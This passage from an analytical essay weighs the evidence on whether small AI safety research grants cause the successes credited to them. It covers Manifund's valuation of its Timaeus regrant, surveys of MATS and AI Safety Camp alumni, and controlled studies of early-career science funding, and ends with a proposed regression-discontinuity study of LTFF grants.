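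Manifund said it treated all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity each year. It seems to have overlooked that selling new shares reduces the stakes of earlier investors. If someone buys 20% of a company, and the company later sells new investors 20% of the enlarged total, the first investor's stake falls to 16%. After three such rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the original stake would have shrunk by almost half.

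The $7.6 million has to fall by only about a third for the conclusion to fail, and several reasonable changes are enough to do that:

| Change to the calculation | Value of the 2023 regrants |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million of Resolution's grant that has no conditions attached | $5.15 million |
| Sell 20% of the equity in each of three later rounds | $3.9 million |
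| Credit Timaeus with 10% of Resolution | $3.8 million |
| Count only the $108 million and sell 20% in each later round | $2.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with half of Resolution | $19.1 million |
| Credit it with half, count only the $108 million and sell 20% in each later round | $6.6 million |

The conclusion does not hold if Timaeus deserves credit for less than about 14% of the $160 million. Even with Manifund's figure of 20%, the conclusion does not hold if each later round sold more than about 12% of the equity.

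According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Part of the remaining $108 million will go to other organizations, because Resolution plans to make its own grants.

Manifund's 20% figure may be too low. Manifund thought that roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but chose the lower figure in case Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, deserved much of the credit. Resolution's launch announcement lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus. If the correct share is half, the claim holds even under the least favorable combination in the table. But much of the grant is for people and computers that Resolution doesn't have yet. It hopes to employ the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years, and *Resolution has a new Agent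 Foundations team* describes a further group that joined after the launch. The share of founders who came from Timaeus doesn't show why Coefficient Giving agreed to fund this growth.

Treating 2023 as a single round lowers the estimated value of Manifund's stake, because its regrantors funded Timaeus before SFF did. If their $143,000 had been a separate first round that bought 20% of Timaeus, and each of four later rounds had also sold 20%, their stake would now be worth about $13 million. Timaeus never sold shares, so nobody can say which way of counting the rounds is right.

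### Later money and later value

Even if everyone agreed on the shares, the result would be measured in money raised, which is a cost. A startup's rising share price reflects the profits investors expect after expenses. Resolution will spend its $160 million, which Coefficient Giving could have spent on something else. If Resolution does as much good as that alternative would have, the choice creates no surplus for Timaeus or its early donors to share.

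If Resolution instead does 10% more good than whatever else Coefficient Giving would have funded, the surplus is worth $16 million. If Timaeus gets credit for 20% of that, and Manifund's regrantors get their undiluted share of Timaeus's credit, their $143,000 is worth about $760,000. That would still be an excellent grant, worth more than five times its cost, but it would cover only 15% of the regranting budget. Resolution would have to do about 68% more good than the alternative to cover the whole budget.

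Follow-on funding shows that later funders, who had more information than the regrantors, thought the work was promising, but it isn't an independent test. Hoogland is fairly sure that Manifund's public support helped significantly in persuading SFF and others to fund Timaeus, and organizations that win early grants can attract later money whatever their merit. The whole $160 million decision was also made by one funder, six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. And AI safety funding has grown enormously since 2023, which would make the early supporters of almost any surviving organization look like good judges.

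Both Richardson and Hoogland said that the grant's main effect was to let the Timaeus team start months earlier. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding without the grant. Chen remembered regrantors waiting for one another to fund Timaeus because they all considered it obviously good, which suggests that someone would have funded it eventually.

A few months can be valuable in a field that moves this quickly. SFF's grant arrived about three months after Manifund's. If the regrant moved all of Timaeus's work forward by three months, and the $3.5 million Timaeus received in 2025 paid for one year, then the regrant gained work that would cost about $875,000 at that scale. That is about six times the size of the regrant, but far less than $7.6 million.

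One reader of Manifund's post suggested a more modest reward, in which the larger, later funder would repay the early one, similar to SFF's speculation grants. Manifund would then have recovered its $143,000. The reader liked that small funders would look for projects a large funder was likely to support anyway. But an early grant usually makes the least difference to those projects, apart from saving time.

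### How much a few hits can prove

Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, "a few successes can prove the value of our program." That is right, whatever the success rate, if one grant caused good worth more than the whole program cost and none of the others did serious harm.

The cases don't meet those conditions. They show that small grants sometimes come at the start of important work, but not how much of that work the grants caused. Whether the cases meet the harm condition is uncertain as long as the Epoch benchmark remains confidential.

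The case histories also don't show how often such successes happen. The seven recipients on Manifund's list received about $741,000, or 14% of the money, and make up 3.5% of the 201 projects on its dashboard. The list would look the same whether these seven were the only successes, a success rate of 3.5%, or the best of 50, a rate of 25%.

Manifund treats Timaeus as the one grant whose success was large enough to justify the whole program. A donor deciding whether to fund the next round needs to know how often such successes occur, because new money can't buy past ones. One success in 201 projects is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. Even if the true rate is one in 201, another program of the same size would have a 37% chance of having no such success.

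The cases are also weak evidence for exploratory grants. Murfet had published dozens of academic papers, Long was an established expert, and Bloom was one of two maintainers of a popular interpretability package. Lin was new to AI but had built an app with more than a million downloads. Of the grantees described here, Clymer was the least proven in the work he proposed, and he received $1,500. This fits what Sempere found about experienced grantees. Programs can still be useful to people who have track records but no employer willing to pay for a new direction, but helping them is different from finding talent among complete beginners.

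The list offers weak evidence that some regrantors choose well. Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch each supported three of the seven recipients, and Becker supported two. Repeated successes are better evidence of skill than a single one, although anyone who makes enough grants will eventually support several winners. When LTFF's managers closed the fund, they likewise attributed its record mostly to the judgment of particular people, and for that reason did not pass its name to their successors, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Manifund's most ambitious plan for 2026 would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more. The 2023 results support the larger budgets more than the smaller ones.

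To find the success rate, a donor could start with the other 194 projects, which Manifund lists publicly. Many of them would be fairly easy to check if they had reports as candid as Bloom's and Hoogland's.

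## Surveys and grantees' own accounts

Manifund chose which of its grants to write about. Surveys can also reach people whom no funder would feature in a fundraising appeal, if those people are asked and reply.

### What people credit for their careers

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 242 people how they had come to work, or to want to work, on existential risk and related causes. It offered $200 for completing a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 people (about 90%) did so. Respondents listed the things since their early teens that had most increased the good they expected to do, then picked the top four. Later they rated 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups from a prepared list.

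Open Philanthropy had no separate category for grants when it sorted the top-four answers. An answer crediting a stipend would have counted toward the organization that paid it or fallen among the 62% of answers that fitted no specific category, such as supportive families and open minds. The closest question about small grants was hypothetical. Open Philanthropy described several kinds of help, including early financial support for students and people working independently, and asked which would have been very useful. Choosing financial support shows that a respondent would have wanted it, but doesn't show what an actual grant changed.

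Most of the influences people reported were also probably too early to reflect LTFF's speculative small grants. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, thought that most dated from 2015 to 2018, and LTFF only turned to such grants in November 2018.

The survey is more useful for judging how far such answers can be trusted. Respondents ranked Open Philanthropy first or second when they saw its name on the prepared list, but it came 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Open Philanthropy told readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, because respondents knew it would see their names and some may have been crediting it for other organizations it funded. A small fund that asks its own grantees whether the money helped should expect similar inflation, and probably more if the grantees hope to apply again.

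Respondents' memories were also unreliable. Rose's team looked closely at 50 questionnaires and found that about 20% of respondents named one organization, work or group among the top four influences on their lives, then preferred a different one when they saw the list.

The response rate was high, but Open Philanthropy and its advisers had mostly invited people whose careers they already thought promising. Rose called the results primarily data about success stories. Someone who took six months of funding in 2018, made little progress and left the field would not have received an invitation. This kind of survey could show how many successful people once had a grant, but not what share of grantees succeeded, which is what a donor needs to know.

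Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes later surveys that again asked people to name their top four influences unprompted. One aim was to evaluate the foundation's own grants. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers, so former grantees who had left the field were probably again missing.

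### Five months after the money ran out

MATS came much closer to surveying people on small grants. Some participants stay for a four-month extension after its ten-week main program. To join the extension that began in April 2024, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. It surveyed those 36 near the end of the extension, when 16 replied, and again about five months later, when 18 did.

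| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Job at an established organization | 3 |
| No job or funding | 3 |
| Co-founded a safety organization | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |

These counts are calculated from rounded percentages. MATS also reports that 6% of respondents, which would be one person, worked at technical safety organizations. That fits the table if the other two people with jobs worked elsewhere, and MATS mentions one who joined a leading AI company in a role unrelated to safety.

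Eleven of the 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety and four more were doing some safety-related work. That looks good for such a short time, though the other 18 people in the group didn't reply. Depending on what they were doing, the share of the whole group doing independent research could be anywhere from 17% to 67%, and the share without work anywhere from 8% to 58%. People with bad news have more reason to ignore a survey, although MATS says the answers matched what its staff had heard from alumni informally.

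About 75% of participants had published something, such as a paper, a forum post or code. In one place MATS says 57% of those who published had a conference paper, but in another it says 57% of the whole group did. If the first figure is right, about 43% of the group had a conference paper.

None of this isolates the effect of the grants. Everyone in the extension had funding, a mentor, and a research manager, who was a MATS staff member who helped with planning and motivation. One person who found a job at a safety organization said it "probably only happened because of MATS." The stipend for those four months may have mattered as much as the mentoring, but people tend to remember a mentor more warmly.

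### Training programs and the grants that follow them

A larger MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS's call for applicants for summer 2026 gives a total of 446 fellows over four years, so the response rate was about 28% if all of them got the survey. An unsigned analysis of the survey breaks down 106 of the replies by each person's latest cohort. About 77% of respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 had received funding since MATS, compared with about 25% of those from cohorts 7.0 to 8.1.

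The difference may exist only because the earlier groups had more time to apply. The analysis also counts a blank answer as no funding and doesn't distinguish a $10,000 stipend from a large grant to a new organization. It gives no figure for independent research.

Its employment figures are hard to believe. It lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension as working at both an AI safety organization and a frontier AI company. But less than a year earlier, MATS's follow-up of that extension had found no clear case of anyone who planned to join such a company and succeeded. The table puts at least 83% of every cohort at AI safety organizations, while the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more. In its call for applicants, MATS says about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, but doesn't explain how it arrived at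 either number.

When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents chose better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. An employer would notice the last three, which fits the idea that early support helps people get hired. But a stipend for someone working alone doesn't come with connections or a reference, so these answers don't necessarily apply to small grants.

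AI Safety Camp works with people at an earlier stage, putting newcomers into small research teams under a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with a search for what participants did afterward. Only 24 people replied to the survey, about 10% of all attendees. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

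Arb then traced 101 participants from three of the camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. That is 8%, compared with 17% in the survey. The two methods covered different people and used different tests, but the gap gives some idea of how much a survey with a low response rate can overstate a program's effect.

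The evaluation wasn't fully independent. AI Safety Camp commissioned it, and Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and that its organizers had been invited to comment on the report before publication.

Arb estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000–30,000 for each new researcher, and compared this with LTFF's upskilling grants, which cost $53,000 for a year of one person's time. The comparison favored LTFF by assuming that every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. If only a quarter did, the cost would be $212,000 per new researcher. But the comparison also left out about $600,000 that the camp's follow-on projects later raised from other funders. The median funded project started with $20,000. If 5–10% of the camp's 249 or so participants became researchers because of it, those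 later grants add $24,000–48,000 to the cost of each new researcher.

A camp, a mentor and two or three small grants may all have helped to produce the same researcher, and each funder can report a success. This has already happened with organizations such as Timaeus and Apollo Research, which are among Manifund's best regrants and also among the startups that MATS says its alumni co-founded. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He may well be right, but if Apollo also needed its early donors, adding up every supporter's claims would count it several times.

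Arb suggested finding out why some participants never moved into AI safety, and whether they had missed a critical source of funding. An answer would be better evidence about small grants than anything the successful participants reported.

### Working alone on a grant

Nobody dropped out of the extension, and all the participants MATS heard from valued the freedom it gave them. In the main program, they were learning how people in the field think, surrounded by events and other people's ideas. During the extension, they could finish their experiments and write them up. Sara Price called it "the most valuable part of MATS" because it gave her more time to explore independently and to work with people outside her own group.

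Not everyone was productive with this freedom, though. Participants split evenly between those who fell short of their goals, met them and exceeded them. Some had trouble with motivation, and others felt isolated or missed the energy of working near a large group. Mentors were around much less than before, so participants had to plan for long stretches without feedback. In one case, new researchers were extending a former participant's work without knowing that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

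The advice they left for later participants was mostly about avoiding isolation:

- Find collaborators early.
- Talk to people at the office, even if it means walking up to them awkwardly.
- Treat the work as a marathon and plan a schedule before starting.
- Have concrete options lined up for afterwards.

Between 30% and 50% of respondents to the first survey, which would be five to eight people, worried about money. They mentioned the cost of computing, their dependence on grants and the personal risk of trying to get into AI safety. Most of those considering independent research worried about how stable it would be.

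These people had more support than many grantees, since they had research managers and many had a desk in a shared office. Although 45% of the group worked remotely, most of the 16 who answered the first survey were based at the London office, so their answers probably understate the group's isolation. Someone who gets an LTFF stipend without MATS may have nobody to talk to about the work from week to week.

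Experienced people in the field have often advised against working independently. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, wrote that many applicants MATS turns down are very capable researchers or engineers for whom independent research would be a worse option. Kidd was defending the value of his own program, but funders have reached similar conclusions. According to Zhang and colleagues, when LTFF considered paying for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree, its managers thought a degree was less hard on a person than independent research, because universities offer more social support and better safeguards for students' mental health. However, they thought he might get less mentoring in alignment than someone on a MATS extension.

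Independence is an advantage for some projects. Zhang described an anonymous grantee who was studying the security of new biotechnology and needed to work discreetly, which is difficult in a university where researchers have to publish. LTFF also argued in 2024 that researchers outside the AI companies may feel freer to criticize them. But beginners may still need someone to point out when an experiment is badly designed.

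### Short grants and slow replies

Delays do more harm when grants are short. By September 2023, LTFF took about two months on average to answer an application, so a researcher on a six-month grant who wanted to avoid a gap in income had to apply again with only four months of work done. Four months into his grant, Joseph Bloom had only a disappointing report to show, and a manager who judged him on it might have turned him down.

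Renewals can work, as when LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, or $160,000 in all. A single two-year grant would have cost the same and spared him three renewals, but LTFF would have lost three chances to stop funding him. Those chances are useful to a fund that expects most exploratory grants to fail. Renewals are harder on grantees, who can't plan beyond the next decision and may prefer projects that look good within four months.

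The applicant whose emails went unanswered in 2023 received an apology. In 2024, LTFF also publicly admitted that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor" and that its response times varied, although it accepted urgent applications in theory. It hoped that mentors and more structured organizations would give trainees a better experience than it could.

The managers' workload explains the delays well enough. It is a weaker excuse for not warning applicants about them, because telling someone that a decision will be late takes much less time than making it. A warning matters to an applicant who is deciding whether to turn down a job.

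### A bridge into jobs

LTFF did not expect most of its independent researchers to stay independent. It said in 2024 that usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to it for money, and that a grant let them do useful research while building a track record for job applications. On this view, small grants should be judged by where grantees are a few years later, and a grantee who publishes little but becomes a good employee elsewhere is a success.

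Grantees seem to have agreed. Almost all of the 16 who described their plans to MATS gave joining an existing safety organization as their first or second choice. Yet five months after the extension, twice as many respondents were doing independent research as working at an established organization. Some of the independent researchers were still looking for permanent positions and doing research in the meantime, so a second grant would have funded a longer wait.

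Four others were doing PhDs, which had been the first choice of at least two of them. A PhD provides supervision and several years of income, so it solves two of the main problems with working alone. The person who co-founded Decode Research had also planned to start an organization. If "jobs" includes PhDs and new organizations, eight of the 18 had found jobs, or nine with the person in industry.

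For the three without work, unemployment was mostly involuntary. MATS described this as a partial failure to prepare them for the end of the program. It thought the usual causes were a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in skills or experience. It also noted that interested researchers outnumbered safety jobs.

That shortage weakens the case for paying people to qualify. If an organization has one opening and two equally good candidates, a grant that helps one of them get the job changes that person's career but doesn't add a researcher to the field. The grant does more good if it makes the grantee better than anyone else the organization could have hired, or if the grantee creates new positions, as the founders of Decode Research may have done. Demand for junior staff has also been growing. LTFF noted in 2024 that companies, universities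 and governments were hiring people earlier and training them on the job, so it planned to fund fewer beginners.

Using grants as a route to a job also conflicts with LTFF's hope that independent researchers would act as a check on AI companies. The fund worried that people who wanted a job at a company would be slow to criticize it. Most participants in the extension were aiming for jobs at the leading AI companies, so a grant may not have made them much freer to speak, even though those companies weren't paying them.

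The other half of the hypothesis, that small grants seldom sustain long independent careers, has less evidence. Smith had two years of support. LTFF funded Robert Miles in April 2019 and was still funding him in the year to March 2024, when it gave him $121,575, including a $71,000 stipend. Miles is unusual because he already had his own audience. LTFF chose both grants as highlights, so they show that long support was possible but not how common it was. The MATS follow-up can't settle the question either, because five months is too short to distinguish a long independent career from a long job search.

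The bridge hypothesis therefore describes what grantees wanted better than it describes what the grants did. Testing what the grants did would require following rejected applicants too. MATS has the names of the 36 applicants it accepted for the 2024 extension and the 14 it turned down. The groups are small and differed from the start, since the accepted applicants had mentors' endorsements and funding, but the extension ended in July 2024, more than two years ago, so there has been time for their careers to develop. If most of the 14 now have jobs similar to those of the 36, the extension was probably less necessary than its participants believe.

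## Controlled studies of early-career grants in other sciences

The 14 applicants MATS turned down are too few to support firm conclusions, and a search found no study comparing funded AI safety applicants with those who narrowly missed funding. Economists and sociologists have made such comparisons in academic science, mostly in medicine.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Suppose a fund scores its applicants from 0 to 100 and gives grants to everyone who scores at least 70. People who score 95 would probably have better careers than people who score 40 even if nobody got a grant. But the difference between 71 and 69 may depend only on one reviewer's mood. If those who scored 71 do clearly better five years later than those who scored 69, and there is no similar jump between 66 and 68 or between 73 and 75, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression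 discontinuity.

Many funders make exceptions to their funding line. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below it get money. Comparing funded with unfunded people would be misleading, because whoever made the exceptions may have known something about the applicants. Researchers instead compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, then adjust for the exceptions. If the group above is 6 percentage points more likely to stay in research, the effect of a grant is about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.6), because being above the line raised the chance of getting one by only 60 points.

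The method fails if reviewers can move a favored applicant above the funding cutoff. It also can't measure how grants affect applicants far from the cutoff, including the outstanding ones hits-based giving depends on.

### Winning once makes it easier to win again

The cleanest case comes from the Netherlands, where the national research council gives recent PhDs early-career grants of €250,000 and follows the review scores without exceptions. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the applicants ranked just above and just below the line. (The title refers to the idea that early success brings more success, whatever the person's ability.)

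| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had raised more than twice as much as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Yet their publications and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff, so the first grant doesn't seem to have brought in later money by improving their work. Bol and colleagues think later reviewers may have given people credit for having won before. They also allow that the first grant may have given winners time to write better proposals.

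Some of the gap arose because narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than narrow winners, though they hadn't left academia or moved abroad. Among those who did apply, about 25% of the narrow losers won, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. By that rough calculation, their lower application rate explains nearly a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs nothing. LTFF rarely gave reasons, so some of its applicants may have given up after falling a tenth of a point short.

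These results make follow-on funding weak evidence that a funder chose well. A funder could pick at random between two equally good applicants and still find, eight years later, that its choice had raised twice as much as the other. Manifund's estimate of a 53-fold return on Timaeus, for example, treats later funding as a measure of merit. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review article, points out that some advantage for previous winners is reasonable because researchers differ in quality. But those differences can't explain a jump in later funding between applicants with nearly identical scores.

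A newer British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), found much the same pattern. It followed 814 people who reached the last stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career competitions between 2006 and 2016. The council funded 408 of them. Winners later raised much more research money than the other finalists, but overall they didn't publish more or attract more citations.

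The British comparison is weaker than the Dutch one because it includes everyone who reached the last stage, however close they were to winning. Stavropoulou and Viney reweighted the two groups to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded traits, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. They also left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere. Removing some of the most successful people from the rejected group should have made the grants look better, but there was still no overall gain in output.

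Women who won received more citations than women who lost, while men showed no such difference. The gap between the two citation estimates has a p-value of about 0.08 if the groups are independent, so it could well be due to chance. In interviews, women who had won stressed the value of protected research time and good maternity policies, which may explain the gap if it is real.

### Effects on the research itself

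Some studies find that early grants modestly increase output. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used every application for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, a gain of 20%, which implies that fellows would have published about five papers without it.

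*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, by the same economists, studied the NIH's standard research grant, the R01. Each grant was worth roughly $1.7 million and also led to only one extra publication. Rejected applicants probably found other funding or joined colleagues who had some. The fellowship is more like a small AI safety grant because it mainly supports one person early in a career, and it seems to have produced its extra paper for far less money.

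Fellowships also helped people stay in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which used applications from 1996 to 2008, found that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The chance of winning an R01, which usually marks the start of an independent career, rose by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

The fellowship results call for caution because NIH staff and institute leaders have some freedom to depart from the reviewers' scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* concludes that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many science funders for this reason. It also finds that the reviewers' recommendations predicted good science and later independence better than the staff's own choices did. This is only a mild argument against letting one person decide, because a regrantor may know applicants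 much better than an NIH official does.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian presidential grants gave young medical scientists no gain over rejected applicants in articles, citations or completed doctoral dissertations. Combining the Russian data with similar medical studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributes it to productive young scientists maturing, which would have happened without a grant.

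### Losers who did better

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on all 11 measures, including earlier papers and citations.

In the year after the decision, the share of scientists still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower among those who narrowly missed a grant than among those who won one. Over ten years, one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving the system for good. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and their papers were cited more. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

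Wang and colleagues tested whether the losers did better only because rejection drove out the weaker scientists. They removed winners with few highly cited papers and many papers overall, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This strongly favored the winners, but the losers still did better. The researchers also tested several other explanations, including better collaborators and moves to new institutions, and none accounted for the gap. They think failure may have taught people something or made them work harder.

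These results call for caution because the estimates that use the funding line most rigorously have p-values of 0.041 and 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Unsuccessful applicants also received $290,000 less from the NIH than the winners over the first five years, while an R01 averaged $1.3 million, so many of them must have won another grant fairly soon. In many cases, then, the study compares getting a large grant now with getting one a little later.

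Judging the effect of a grant also requires counting the people who left. If 80% of the winners and 69% of the losers stayed active, and everyone who stayed published the same number of papers, then at the hit rates above the losers would have produced about 4% more highly cited papers per original applicant, including those who left. By that measure science lost nothing, though some of the people who left may have given up a career they wanted.

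Rejected applicants also succeeded in the Dutch study, where 19% of the narrow losers became full professors, compared with 28% of the narrow winners. About two-thirds of the narrow winners who became professors (19 of every 28) would therefore probably have done so without the grant. So *k*, the share of successes that depended on the grant, is about 32% for Dutch professorships near the funding cutoff. A program that counted all its professors as successes would claim about three times as many as it had caused.

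### Longer grants and faster ones

None of these studies tests how a grant should be designed, which matters for programs that often pay for six months at a time. The best-known evidence on grant design comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that supports scientists for long periods and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined 73 life scientists whom HHMI began funding between 1993 and 1995, following their work through 2006. It compared them with equally accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

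The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists, and their research moved in newer directions. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." Joseph Bloom's funders tolerated short-term failure, but six-month grants with frequent renewals look more like NIH grants.

However, HHMI's scientists were already distinguished, and the study can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effects of HHMI's prestige and its skill at picking people who were about to do well. The study supports giving proven researchers longer grants, but it doesn't show whether beginners would use the extra time equally well.

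Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu set up in 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research, is the nearest match for speed. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, it offered $10,000 to $500,000 and aimed to decide within 48 hours. RealKM (2021) reports that it received 4,000 serious applications within a week and made more than 260 grants from over $50 million raised in 2020, or roughly $190,000 each.

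The organizers later asked recipients what the money had changed. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. One example was SalivaDirect, a successful COVID-19 test from Yale. Its developers couldn't get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, even though the university had an endowment of over $30 billion.

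Taken literally, the survey implies a *k* of 64%, twice the figure for Dutch professorships. The outcomes are too different for a direct comparison, and quick funding may matter more in a pandemic. Grateful recipients also had strong reason to overstate how much they needed the grant. The organizers could have checked by asking a sample of the thousands of people they turned down whether their projects went ahead. If the recipients were right and the two groups were similar, only about a third of the rejected projects would have gone ahead.

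The US National Science Foundation's Small Grants for Exploratory Research were closer in purpose to the AI safety funds. The foundation made nearly 5,000 of these grants between 1990 and 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding, cites a study that judged one in ten of them to have produced transformative results. That is a high success rate, but the study counts successes only among recipients, so some of those results might have come without the grants.

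### How far the results carry over

Almost everyone in these studies was an academic with a PhD or medical degree and the support of an institution. A scientist who narrowly missed an R01 usually still had a salary, a laboratory and colleagues. An independent AI safety researcher whose application fails may have none of these, and may take an unrelated job within weeks. A grant could therefore have a larger effect in AI safety, especially on whether people stay in the field.

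Other differences suggest instead that AI safety grants had a smaller effect than the Dutch ones. LTFF's average grant of about $38,000 was a small fraction of a Dutch early-career grant and may have been too little to change a career. A stipend from a small fund may impress reviewers less than a prize that every Dutch academic recognizes. A good programmer who is refused a grant can often save enough from a year in industry to try again, which few biologists can do without a laboratory. Some rejected AI safety applicants will also have found money from another small fund.

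Citations are also a reasonable measure in medicine, where nearly everyone publishes in journals, but less so in AI safety. None of the studies covers anything like an upskilling grant to someone without research training. The academic results are a good reason to doubt that most successful grantees owed their success to the grant, but they can't provide a value of *k* for AI safety.

### A study the funds could run

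EA Funds could use LTFF's stored scores to test the effect of LTFF grants directly. It could find everyone who scored within half a point of the funding threshold, funded or not, and see what they were doing at least two years later.

The researchers would need to decide in advance which outcomes to measure. The main outcome could be whether a person still works on AI safety, with separate measures for research or tools that others use. They should record later funding too, but not count it as success. Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which applicants got the money.

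A study needs more applicants when the grant's effect is smaller. The table assumes groups of equal size and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column applies if applicants with higher scores would have done better even without a grant, so the analysis has to adjust for scores. When scores are spread evenly on both sides of the funding cutoff, a linear adjustment roughly quadruples the required sample.

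| Outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners | Applicants needed, no adjustment | Applicants needed, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working on AI safety | 40% | 70% | 80 | 310 |
| Still working on AI safety | 40% | 60% | 190 | 750 |
| Still working on AI safety | 40% | 50% | 770 | 3,100 |
| A rare, major success | 5% | 10% | 860 | 3,400 |

LTFF probably had about 260 applicants who scored within half a point of its funding threshold from January 2022 to March 2024. Judging by the figure Bergal and colleagues gave for the later rise in the threshold, about 28% of grants from earlier in 2022 had scored less than half a point above it. The same share of all 468 grants in the two payout reports would be about 130, and a similar number of applicants may have scored just below the threshold. A sample of 260 could detect a difference of about 17 percentage points without adjusting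 for scores, or 33 with the adjustment. It would have very little chance of detecting a change in rare, major successes.

Rejected applicants who found other money would weaken the test further. If 30% of the narrowly rejected applicants got an equivalent grant from Lightspeed or another funder, a true effect of 24 points would show up as about 17.

LTFF's managers knew the threshold and may also have moved applicants across it. NIH reviewers couldn't control precisely which side an applicant landed on, and Wang and colleagues checked whether scores bunched at the line and found that they didn't. EA Funds could run the same check. If it found many applicants at 2.5 and few at 2.4, it could instead use the scores managers gave before any discussion.

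Comparing applicants from before and after LTFF raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 may work better. An applicant who scored 2.3 in the summer of 2022 got a grant, while one with the same score the following January did not, so a study could compare them without adjusting for score. At LTFF's average pace, about 55 grants before November 2022 went to applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5. With as many rejected applicants from the later period, the study could detect a difference of about 25 points.

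The drawback is that FTX collapsed at about the same time, which made it harder for everyone to find work or funding. Researchers could estimate that effect from applicants who scored well above 2.5 in both periods, though adjusting for it would make the result less precise. The applications that the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold in 2023 offer another comparison, if the fund never paid for some of them.

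Tracing 260 people would cost only $26,000, at two hours each and $50 an hour. Paying each of them $100 to answer questions would bring the total to $52,000. Rejected applicants never agreed to be studied, so EA Funds should ask for their consent before sending questionnaires and publish only group totals.

The results would give a value of *k* for the break-even calculation. If 50% of narrow winners and 40% of narrow losers were still in the field, *k* would be 20%, and ten $50,000 grants would have added one person at a cost of $500,000. If the figures were 70% and 40%, each added person would cost about $167,000.

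A new fund could get a clearer answer by holding a lottery among borderline applicants. Because chance would decide who got the money, the analysis wouldn't need to adjust for scores, and 190 applicants would be enough to detect a 20-point difference. If 95 of them won grants averaging $38,000, the fund would spend about $3.6 million, most of which it would probably have given to similar people anyway. The Transformative AI Fund could start with its first borderline applications and would have two-year results for them by late 2028.
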